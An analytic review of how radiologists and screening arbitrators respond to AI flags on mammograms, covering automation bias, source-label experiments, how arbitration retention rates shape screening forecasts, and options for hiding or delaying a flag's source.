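RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, gave the right rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Experience helped most when the supposed AI had rated an image too high. On a measure of how much these high ratings biased the radiologists' own ratings, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. But a review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), reports that all three groups were equally susceptible when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding.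 An arbitrator faces that kind of error when a colleague flags a cancer and the AI doesn't, so experience may offer little protection in those cases.

A newer British study also found that radiologists were misled most when the AI missed a cancer. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) unaided to 39% (5 or 6) with the AI.

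On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, whereas deference would have lowered it. This is possibly because the system displayed every area scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers. In one healthy case with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading alone, and two did so with the AI.

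A general drop in flagging during the second round could also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked would help distinguish this from deference, because deference should have raised it. The eye-tracking results give some support to deference, since readers fixated less often on images whose cancers the AI had missed (0.44 times a second against 0.47), but such a small change may not explain much of the loss in sensitivity.

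Results from other experiments differ on how easily wrong advice misleads people. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when a language model gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, but laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

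Repeating an AI's mistakes also doesn't show that someone gave its advice too much weight. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a radiologist who copied all of the AI's 40 ratings in the main set would have been right 70% of the time. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71%. The wrong advice misled the inexperienced group most, but they would still have done better by copying every rating, because they each rejected about six correct ratings and corrected only two or three wrong ones.

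These percentages also depend on the mix of right and wrong advice the researchers chose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the experiment measured responses to purported advice, not to a working product.

### Identical advice under different labels

The radiologists in these experiments might have repeated a colleague's mistakes just as readily. To find out, an experimenter has to give people the same advice under different labels.

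Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the effect of labeling advice as AI-generated on 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

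Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, about half the 1.00-point drop they gave advice that was wrong. The other physicians also rated advice labeled as AI slightly lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

The label had no detectable effect on the diagnoses. Both groups were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, regardless of its labeled source. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed every case that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed all of those cases correctly. Gaube and colleagues concluded that physicians tend to agree with advice in general. Much of what Dratsch and colleagues observed may therefore be a response that advice from any source would produce.

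This experiment could still have missed a moderate label effect. If physicians followed "AI" advice less, they would become less accurate when it was right and more accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes could cancel out in their overall accuracy. Comparing the label's effect on right and wrong advice avoids this problem. The difference was not significant in either group (p = 0.39 for radiologists and 0.11 for the others), but the test is weak because each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice.

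In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice, again labeled "AI" or "human". Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. This time the "AI" label improved diagnoses. For advice without a mark, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high under the "AI" label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). Because all the advice was correct, this suggests that physicians followed it more when they thought it came from an AI.

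The effect may be smaller for the kind of flag that arbitrators see. In the same model, the odds ratio is only about 1.2 for advice with a mark on the image, although the difference between marked and unmarked advice could be due to chance. The label's benefit was also not statistically significant among radiologists or other physicians when each group was analyzed separately. Because the experiment included no wrong advice, the researchers could not tell whether the label made people trust the AI too much or helped them make better use of good advice.

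In the results, physicians rated AI and human advice practically the same (a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, p = 0.77), although the abstract states that they rated AI advice higher. Radiologists did report more confidence in their own diagnoses after advice labeled "AI", by 0.32 points.

Across the two experiments, radiologists' opinions of the advice were a poor predictor of whether they followed it. In 2021 they rated the advice labeled "AI" lower but did not detectably follow it less. In 2023 they rated the two sources about equally, but physicians as a whole seem to have followed the "AI" advice more. The London arbitrators' lukewarm answers about trusting the AI are therefore weak evidence about how they treated its flags.

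In more recent experiments, labels also affected opinions more than actions. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only 1% in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. That finding is only about ratings and may not carry over to decisions.

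Experiments that rely on people's guesses about the source are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* asked licensed mental health clinicians to evaluate psychological advice without telling them who had written it. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased towards experts, or may have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert.

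van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked at how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. In the first experiment, 46 laypeople judged whether X-rays showed a broken bone, and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice that supposedly came from an AI or from other participants. They agreed with right advice 82% of the time and with wrong advice 26% of the time, and the label made no detectable difference. But they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to "AI" advice.

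To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for and against the advice until one side reaches a threshold. The evidence built up at the same rate under both labels, but the threshold was higher for advice labelled "AI", meaning people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. People were again more cautious towards the AI in a second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

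If arbitrators respond in the same way, an "AI" label would make them examine a case more carefully without pushing them towards either answer. This would fit the Strasbourg finding that readers corrected more errors when they knew the source. However, the laypeople were judging under time pressure, and the label may not make an arbitrator who already examines each case carefully any more cautious.

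A label can also change decisions by suggesting how accurate the source is. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) held accuracy constant in an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians diagnosed urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, which the researchers randomly presented as coming from either AI or an established decision-support tool. The same design would suit studies of arbitration well if it compared AI with a colleague instead.

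### How arbitration differs from taking advice

Participants in these label experiments received one opinion, but an arbitrator receives two that conflict. Gaube and colleagues suggested in 2021 that advice may anchor physicians to a diagnosis and make them look for features that fit it. Two conflicting opinions would pull the arbitrator in opposite directions, which should leave them freer to rely on the images. But when the opinions are evenly balanced, even a slight preference for one source could decide the case. Both effects are conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the labels on two opposed opinions. The Japanese seniors did face two opposed opinions and sided with the junior 63% of the time, but they always knew which opinion was the AI's.

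*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes closer to a dispute, because clinicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The two diagnoses differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases, and were correct 96% of the time when they did. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were correct only 32% of the time. Evidently, people do not always discount an AI's opinion when it conflicts with their own.

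The ear study probably overstates how often an arbitrator would side with an AI. Its clinicians made many errors at first and corrected 384 of them after seeing the AI's advice. An AI flag in breast screening is much less reliable, since most flagged women are healthy. The clinicians also had no colleague supporting their first diagnosis, whereas an arbitrator has one when the first reader has judged the case normal.

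Knowing that a case is disputed should protect an arbitrator from some of the mistakes the British eye-tracking study found. A radiologist reading with an AI may look less closely at an image that the AI has left unmarked. At arbitration, a colleague has already flagged the cancer and usually pointed to a particular spot. An arbitrator could still dismiss that flag because the AI disagreed, but would be less likely to overlook the tumour. This is a plausible inference from how people read images, but none of these experiments tested it at arbitration.

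Arbitrators learn from experience that most disputed cases are harmless, and this same knowledge may encourage them to overrule lone flags from any source. They would then dismiss many AI flags even if the AI label had no effect, which could hide a modest tendency to defer to the AI.

Seniority is the feature with the most evidence behind it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. For scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern for mammograms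 that the supposed AI had rated too high.

Senior physicians' resistance can also lead them to reject good advice. In the ear study, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 26 times and were right only 11 times. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. The experienced examiners were more likely to change to an incorrect decision. The paper suggests they may have been averse to algorithms, but they might have treated a colleague's advice the same way.

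These studies suggest that a senior arbitrator will be harder to sway with a false AI flag, and perhaps with a correct one too. They are much weaker evidence that seniority makes people discount AI in particular. The groups were small, and researchers cannot assign experience at random. Gaube and colleagues did vary the label in a 2021 experiment with specialists and non-specialists. The AI label lowered the specialists' ratings but did not detectably change their diagnoses.

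The arbitrator also answers for the final decision. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA press release that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but the experiment did not test this. Accountability could also make arbitrators more reluctant to overrule a flag. If a woman later develops cancer at the spot the AI marked, the arbitrator will have to explain why they dismissed it, whereas a needless recall is a routine part of screening.

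Some evidence for this pressure comes from *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025), which asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung cancer scan. When the AI recommended immediate further tests and the radiologist recommended waiting six months, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.57 when there was no AI. Participants did not penalise a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI.

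A radiologist who expected this reaction might hesitate to overrule an AI flag, but the survey measured patients' views, not radiologists' decisions. It also had no condition in which a second radiologist recommended further tests, so participants may have objected to a doctor recommending less testing than another reader, human or AI. If an arbitrator overrules a flag, the woman may never learn that there was a disagreement unless the service tells her or a cancer appears later.

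How arbitrators treat AI may change as they gain experience with it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* suggests that an expert's initial aversion could give way to automation bias as the AI becomes familiar. Seeing the AI's mistakes may not prevent this, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In that research, according to DHInsights, physicians judged how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked in patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as sensitive or insensitive to it.

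Arbitrators also receive one-sided evidence. They soon learn from further tests which of the AI flags they upheld were false alarms, but they may never learn that a flag they overruled had marked a cancer. An arbitrator who judged the AI only by these early results would see many of its mistakes and few of their own, and could start to discount its flags even after trusting them at first.

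## What source-dependent arbitration does to forecasts of screening performance

Most forecasts of how an AI reader would change a screening programme come from archived mammograms. Researchers run the AI system on old images, replace one of the two original readers' opinions with the AI's, and count the women whom the new pair would have recalled. But the AI often disagrees with the remaining reader on cases where the two original readers agreed. These cases would now go to arbitration, but usually no arbitrator ever reviewed them, so the researchers have to assume what an arbitrator would have decided.

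### How retention rates enter a forecast

The number of cancers that a programme finds is:

cancers found = D + Σ (nₚ × rₚ)

D is the number of women with cancer whom the programme recalls without arbitration. The sum runs over the patterns of flags that go to arbitration, such as "AI only" or "first reader only". For each pattern p, nₚ is the number of women with cancer who have that pattern, and rₚ is their retention rate at arbitration. The same formula applied to healthy women gives the number of false recalls.

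Archived images are enough to calculate D and every nₚ, but measuring rₚ, which includes any label effect, requires arbitrators. In the London study, the AI flagged 105 women with interval or next-round cancers and 3,124 healthy women. If knowing the source made arbitrators 10 percentage points less likely to recall each of these women, they would recall about 10 fewer women with cancer and about 310 fewer healthy women.

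The simplest choice is to stop counting before arbitration, which amounts to assuming a retention rate of 100%. Kelly and colleagues did this with the first reader's and the AI's flags at five NHS services. Cancer detection rose by 17.7% under a rule that sends every flagged case to arbitration, and by 20.2% under one that sends only disagreements. They report the 17.7% in their abstract without mentioning that it comes from before arbitration.

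When Warren and colleagues had readers arbitrate cases from two of those services, the AI arm's lead in cancers detected fell from 17% before arbitration to 3% afterward.

### Reusing decisions from the archive

Sharma and colleagues simulated arbitration from the records of 275,900 examinations in Britain and Hungary. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one. Otherwise they used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases matched the first reader's.

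Under this rule, the retention rate is zero for AI flags on women whom both original readers had passed, whether the flag marks a cancer or a false alarm. Nobody arbitrated these cases, so the second reader's decision stands. The simulated programme could detect an additional cancer only if the first reader had also flagged it and the original process had dismissed it.

Replacing the second reader raised the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%. The human readers had disagreed on only 3.3% of examinations, so at least 9% of all examinations, or about 25,000, went to simulated arbitration even though the human readers had agreed on them. So in most simulated arbitrations, the rule could only reproduce the decision the human readers had agreed on.

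The results look as one would expect from such a rule. Sensitivity fell slightly with the AI, from 86.1% to 83.9% in Britain and from 88.8% to 87.5% in Hungary. The recall rate stayed at 3.8% in Britain and fell from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary. Sharma and colleagues correctly report that detection was non-inferior within their 10% margin. But the small fall in sensitivity is weak evidence about whether the AI could find extra cancers, because the rule discarded any that only the AI had flagged.

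Arbitrators in working clinics uphold some of these flags. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service that used AI as an additional reader after ordinary double reading. Across two pilots and a period of live use, the AI sent 2,606 cases to review, which led to 70 more recalls and 24 more cancers detected. A simulation of the same workflow with a retention rate of zero would have predicted no extra recalls or cancer detections.

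The reuse rule also makes two incompatible assumptions about the source label. Where the human readers had disagreed, the simulation reuses the arbitrators' decision about a colleague's flag, which assumes that the label has no effect. Where both had passed the woman, it assumes that an AI flag would never persuade anyone. The second reader's pass is also a poor substitute for a fresh look, because that reader had never seen the AI's mark and may have been swayed by the first reader's opinion.

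### Treating the arbitrator's decision as unknown

Another approach is to test many retention rates to see which would make the AI worthwhile. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell did this in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), using 108,970 consecutive screens from Western Australia. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 20,120 screens that had no real arbitration decision. In each of 1,000 simulations, the researchers assigned recalls at random, with set probabilities for screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and healthy women.

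The programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. If the arbitrators recalled every woman with cancer among the disputed screens, the figure would rise to 7.30, a gain of about 36 cancers in the whole cohort. For any gain to be more than 95% certain, the arbitrators would have to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers and all of the disputed screen-detected ones. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would have to recall 91% of the interval cancers.

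A second condition is that the arbitrators recall no more than 6.5% of the healthy women in the disputed group. Above that, the recall rate would exceed the programme's 3.38%.

These conditions would be hard to meet together, because an arbitrator who recalls 63% of the interval cancers and 6.5% of the healthy women is almost ten times as likely to recall a woman with an interval cancer as a healthy one. In the AI arm, the London pairs upheld only 27% of the flags on interval cancers, the same share as for healthy women. In the human arm, they upheld 38% of the flags on interval cancers. The programmes differ in their screening intervals and AI systems, so the London rates cannot be applied directly to Australia, but they make 63% look very optimistic.

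Marinovich and colleagues do not have to guess how arbitrators treat AI, because anyone who learns how often arbitrators really uphold flags can look up the corresponding result. But the probabilities they assign to a flag being upheld depend on the woman's outcome, not on who flagged her. If arbitrators upheld most of the human readers' flags and few of the AI's, an average of the two rates would be right only for the mix of flags that produced it.

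### Simulating a third reader

*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction for population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulates an arbitrator using the past performance of real ones. In the screening programme of Victoria, Australia, third readers had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 56.3% on the cases that reached them. In each disputed case, the simulated third reader therefore recalls the woman with a probability of 97.5% if she had cancer and 43.7% if she did not.

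When AI replaced one reader with this arbitrator in place, the programme found 33 more cancers and made 354 fewer false recalls across 149,105 screening episodes. Human readings fell by 48% overall, although third readings for arbitration rose by 11.6%.

The 97.5% comes from disputes between two people, and most of the cancers recorded in such disputes are ones the third reader recalled. A wrongly dismissed cancer enters the count only if symptoms appear before the next screen. If the next screen finds it, the woman counts as healthy and the dismissal as correct. This kind of counting can produce a high rate. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues recorded 697 cancers that consensus discussions had upheld after a flag from one radiologist, and 117 interval cancers in women whose cases the discussions had dismissed. Even if all 117 of those cases had a flag from only one radiologist, the discussions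 would have upheld 86% of the cancers counted.

Cancers that only an AI flags are likely to be harder to see, since a trained reader has missed them. Frazer and colleagues use almost the same argument against reusing an earlier reader's opinion as the arbitration decision. They write that a difficult cancer is difficult for any reader, so two readers will often both miss it. But their own third reader has the same 97.5% chance of recognising each cancer, however faint.

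The forecast gain of 33 cancers would disappear if the Victorian third readers dismissed just 33 more cancers than the simulation assumes. The London pairs overruled AI flags on 28 interval cancers in a study less than a third the size.

Frazer and colleagues also modelled how people might respond to the AI. When a simulated reader disagrees with the AI, the reader switches to the AI's opinion with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 50%. In the neutral version, which represents automation bias, the reader switches whether or not the AI is right. In the positive version, the reader switches only when the AI is right, and in the negative version, only when it is wrong. When AI replaces one of the first two readers, the third reader is the only person affected. In the neutral and negative versions, that reader would have to switch in about 30% of disagreements before the programme's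 sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading.

All three versions move the reader towards the AI. None represents an arbitrator who would uphold a colleague's flag but overrule the same flag from an AI. At p = 0 the label has no effect, and as p rises the arbitrator defers more. The result of 30% is therefore reassuring only about deference. To cover discounting, the model would also need the probability that the arbitrator dismisses an AI flag they would otherwise have upheld.

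### The London study with different retention rates

The London figures show how much the choice of retention rate can change a forecast. The table applies four sets of rates to the flags in the AI arm. The second and third rows are calculated as if all flags had gone to arbitration. The counts of healthy women come from rounded percentages.

| Retention rates applied to the AI arm | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | Healthy women recalled (of 44,879) |
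|---|---|---|
| Every flag kept | 473 | about 5,300 |
| Rates of the Victorian third readers | about 460 | about 2,300 |
| Rates in the London human arm | about 375 | about 2,130 |
| Actual decisions of the London pairs | 356 | about 1,440 |

For comparison, 347 women with cancer and about 1,570 without were recalled in the human arm. A forecaster who used the Victorian rates would have expected the pairs in the AI arm to recall over 100 more women with cancer, and about 900 more without, than they did.

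The third row comes closest to estimating what would have happened if the pairs had treated both arms alike. They would have recalled about 20 more women with interval or next-round cancers and about 700 more healthy women, or roughly 35 healthy women for each extra cancer.

Many of those 20 women would have gone to the clinic because the AI had boxed the wrong place. If it had boxed the cancer in 57% of them, as it had in the overruled cases that the researchers could check, only 11 or 12 of the extra recalls would have pointed at the cancer, with about 60 false recalls for each. If one missed cancer is again weighted as equal to 32 needless recalls, the pairs' strictness did very little harm when all 20 cancers are counted, and did good when only those 11 or 12 are. It therefore looks less plainly mistaken than the 93 overruled cancers suggest.

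However, the figure of 700 mixes different patterns of flags. At the first centre, women whom both readers flagged went straight to recall. Subtracting the number of arbitrations from the number of flagged women gives about 750 such women in the human arm and about 360 in the AI arm. These automatic recalls raise the human arm's retention rate without any decision by an arbitrator.

Of the cases that actually went to arbitration at that centre, the pairs recalled about 26% in the human arm and 23% in the AI arm. Applying the 26% rate to the AI arm would add roughly 70 recalls, though the figure could be anywhere from none to about 150 because the percentages are rounded. The cruder calculation, which applies the centre's overall retention rate, adds about 600 false recalls there and only 3 later cancers.

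The second centre sent every flagged case to arbitration, so its retention rates reflect only the arbitrators' decisions. Applying the human arm's rates there would have led to the recall of about 15 more women later diagnosed with cancer and 155 more without it, or about 10 false recalls per cancer. Even if only 57% of those cancers had a correct box, there would have been about 18 false recalls for each correctly marked cancer, well below 32. On these figures, the pairs seem to have been too strict. But the rates are based on few cancers, and flags raised by two colleagues may have increased the human arm's rates. The London data therefore cannot settle whether the pairs' strictness did more harm than good. Retention rates for each pattern of flags, separately for women with and without cancer, would be better evidence than either calculation.

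### What a forecast can claim without arbitration data

Researchers can forecast the number of arbitrations fairly well, because it depends only on how often the readers disagree. Warren and colleagues found that the increases in arbitrations in London were broadly in line with earlier simulations. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, they estimated savings in reading time of 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

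Even the number of flags can change when a service starts using the system. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system on new mammograms at two services, without affecting anyone's care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women in the first weeks, compared with 6.5% in the archived images. The researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. Changes in the number of flags also alter the retention rates. In London, extra flags on healthy women mostly led to extra dismissals, so a forecaster who multiplies a larger number of flags by a fixed retention rate will predict too many recalls.

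Forecasts of cancers found and women recalled need more caution. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, itself a simulation, notes that similar studies had found lower, equal or higher sensitivity with AI, depending on the threshold or the group of women studied. The invented arbitration decisions may also explain some of that variation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of real programmes and trials, found changes in recall ranging from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. It suggests that the direction depends on the threshold and on how services arbitrate disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. That is plausible, but it rests on only six studies, which used AI in different ways.

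Without arbitration data, researchers can still report the break-even retention rate, which is the share of flagged cancers that arbitrators must keep for the AI arm to match the human arm. In London, the AI arm had 473 flagged cancers and the human arm found 347, so the arbitrating pairs needed to keep 73%. They kept 75%. A forecaster could have calculated the 73% from the archived flags and the human arm's results, but would have needed arbitrators' decisions to predict whether the AI arm would reach it. Researchers could collect those decisions on a sample of cases, with the AI's opinion presented as it would be in the clinic.

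## Ways to hide, delay or explain the source of a flag

A service that introduces an AI reader has to decide what its arbitrators will see and when. The table lists six design options and how five studies used them: those in London, Stockholm and Strasbourg, GEMINI in Aberdeen, and a Hungarian rollout of AI as an additional reader. An option that none of the five used is only a proposal, as far as these studies show.

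| Option | What it should correct | Use in the five studies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical marks with no source | Any label effect | Tested in Strasbourg, on second readers who had one opinion to judge |
| Arbitrator reads first and sees the source afterwards | Deference | Partly used in London, but not compared with another order |
| Measured reliability for each type of finding | Wrong beliefs about the AI | Not used; Strasbourg readers had a general summary |
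| Confidence scores, fewer flags and fewer boxes | Weak flags that look like strong ones, and distraction | Scores used in Stockholm; stricter thresholds simulated in Aberdeen and Hungary |
| Feedback on outcomes | Wrong beliefs about the AI and about one's own decisions | Not tested; London readers had practice cases with known outcomes |
| Very high scores go straight to recall | Overruling of the AI's strongest flags | Not used |

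### Two services where arbitrators knew the flag was the AI's

The Aberdeen and Hungarian services did not try to hide the source of a flag. GEMINI covered 10,889 women screened by NHS Grampian in 2023. Two people read each mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of the three saw the opinion of Mia, the AI system. If they decided against a recall but Mia had flagged the case, two or three senior readers reviewed it. Under the evaluation plan published with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the senior readers received the AI's output, any earlier arbitration decision, the previous mammograms and the clinical notes. The output was a recommendation to recall, with yellow outlines around up to three areas.

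The Hungarian service, described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used an earlier version of Mia in the same way at four sites. In an extended pilot, three senior radiologists each reviewed every flag, and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. In live use, a single radiologist decided each case. The right-hand columns of the table show what each service's results would have been if the AI had used a stricter threshold and the arbitrators had made the same decisions.

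| Service | Flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers | PPV | Flags, stricter threshold | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% | 896 | 45 | 10 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 59% | 274 | 14 | 11 |
| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 23% | 457 | 24 | 10 |

(A first Hungarian pilot, with 396 flags, seems to have covered some of the same screens as the extended one. The 2,606 Hungarian reviews therefore concerned about 2,210 separate cases.)

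The GEMINI panels were told to recall women with subtle changes, yet they upheld about the same share of flags as the Hungarian radiologists in live use and the Stockholm panels (4.6%). None of the GEMINI panels worked without this instruction, so the similar share doesn't show that it failed. The panels made 55 extra recalls, compared with about 38 expected, partly because the AI flagged more women than planned.

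The AI was not alone in flagging four of the 11 cancers in GEMINI. These four had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the arbitrator decided against a recall without knowing the AI's opinion. The panels reversed those decisions, so knowing that a flag came from AI did not stop senior readers from acting on it. A second look by more people might have led to a recall in some of the four cases without any AI.

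In GEMINI, the PPV of the extra recalls (20%) was close to that of the centre's routine recalls (21.9%). An outcome test would therefore give no sign that the panels held AI flags to a stricter standard, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because routine recalls include many obvious cancers. In the Hungarian pilot, the PPV was much higher for the extra recalls (59%) than for routine ones (19.7%), but the gap nearly closed in live use (23% against 19.4%).

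One possible reason is that women in the pilots had already received their results before the extra review, so a recall meant contacting someone who believed she was clear. Radiologists may well have wanted stronger evidence before retracting a normal result. In live use, women received their results only after the review. But between the two periods, the service also raised the AI's threshold and went from three opinions to one, and the radiologists gained experience, so the figures cannot show which change mattered.

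The GEMINI panels spent 30 seconds or less on each of 63% of the flags (848 women) and recalled only 7 of these women, 3 of whom had cancer. The paper interprets this speed as a sign that senior readers were willing and able to override the AI. The quick decisions are good evidence that the panels did not defer to the AI. Whether the 1,290 dismissals were right depends on how many of those women are later found to have cancer, and the three-year follow-up was not yet available when the paper was published.

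### What other trials let arbitrators see

The largest trial under way is EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 British centres. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three procedures:

- Two people read the images, as now.
- The AI replaces the second reader and examines the images after a human expert has done so.
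- The AI examines the images first, and the human readers know its decision. One person reads the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones.

Disagreements go to the centre's usual arbitrator or panel. The registration does not specify whether arbitrators will know which opinion is the AI's. In the second procedure they could probably work it out, since there is only one human opinion.

An arbitrator should weigh the same pair of opinions differently in the two AI procedures. If a reader passes a case without seeing the AI's flag, the arbitrator has two separate readings to compare. If the reader knew about the flag and passed the case anyway, the reader has already considered and rejected the AI's opinion, which is a stronger reason to overrule the flag. Agreement with the flag is weaker evidence when the reader knew about it, because the reader may simply have followed it. An arbitrator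 who doesn't know which procedure applied cannot make this adjustment.

EDITH will record reader behaviour by AI vendor, threshold and reader experience, but it randomises whole procedures, so it cannot isolate the effect of labelling a flag's source. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028.

Other protocols show arbitrators the AI's output. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI. Cases that the AI gave its top risk score of 10 went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist was concerned. The meeting consisted of those two radiologists and a programme director, all with access to the AI's results. The Leeds trial, LIBRA, did the same in half of its cases, according to ISRCTN.

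### Identical marks with no source

To hide the source, the screening software would have to show every opinion in the same form, such as a plain box of standard size with no comment. Human readers would draw their boxes on screen instead of sketching on paper. This would remove the label effect, whether arbitrators had been discounting AI flags or deferring to them, because they could no longer tell the sources apart.

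Hiding the source of a flag also removes useful information. In the invented example used earlier to explain bias, the arbitrator judged 200 human flags and 200 AI flags doubtful. There were 10 cancers among the human flags and 2 among the AI flags, so an arbitrator who knew the source was correct to recall the first group and overrule the second. Without the source, the arbitrator sees a single group of 400 women with 12 cancers, a risk of 3%, which is almost exactly at the cut-off. Compared with those decisions, overruling all 400 flags would miss 10 more cancers and spare 190 healthy women a recall. Recalling all 400 women would find 2 more cancers but add 198 needless recalls. If one missed cancer counts as 32 needless recalls, either choice does a net harm equal to about 130 needless recalls.

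In the other version of the example, the doubtful AI flags include 12 cancers, but a biased arbitrator overrules them. The combined group has 22 cancers, a risk of 5.5%, so an arbitrator who doesn't know the source of the flags would recall everyone. That is the right decision for both kinds of flag, and it avoids the entire loss from the bias, which was equivalent to 196 needless recalls. Blinding therefore helps when arbitrators badly misjudge the AI, but does harm when they judge it well.

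The AI's lack of access to earlier mammograms is the clearest example of why arbitrators should know a flag's source. GEMINI's panels gave "no notable change" since the last mammogram as the reason for 53.6% of their dismissals. Arbitrators can check the earlier images without knowing who raised a flag, but knowing helps them decide how much weight to give it. A colleague who flags an unchanged spot has usually seen that it is unchanged and is worried anyway, so the colleague's flag deserves more weight than the same flag from the AI, which did not have that information.

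The only direct evidence comes from Strasbourg, where second readers corrected more errors when they knew the source. That counts against hiding the source, although those readers were not settling a dispute between two opinions.

Blinding may also fail because the position of a box can still suggest its source. Where the AI is an additional reader, the extra review itself can suggest that the flag came from the AI. In that workflow, a service could make the source less certain by including in the same review list, in the same format, flags that human readers had raised and arbitrators had dismissed, but senior staff would have to read those cases twice. Blinding also means removing human readers' comments, and a sentence about why a spot looks wrong may be the most useful thing on the form.

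### The arbitrator's own reading first

A service can delay revealing the source of a flag rather than hide it permanently. The arbitrator would first read the images unaided and record a decision, then see where both readers had placed marks, and finally learn which reader had placed each one. The arbitrator could change the decision at each step, and the software would keep every version.

This order should limit deference, since the arbitrator looks at the whole image before any box directs their attention. It would also produce data that no screening service now has. A change in the arbitrator's decision after the second step shows the influence of the marks, and a change after the third shows the influence of the source. The measured influence of the source would be slightly too low if people dislike changing their minds, but a service could collect this data on every disputed case.

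In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the pairs saw the images first but entered a decision only after seeing everything, so there is no record of what they thought before they saw the opinions.

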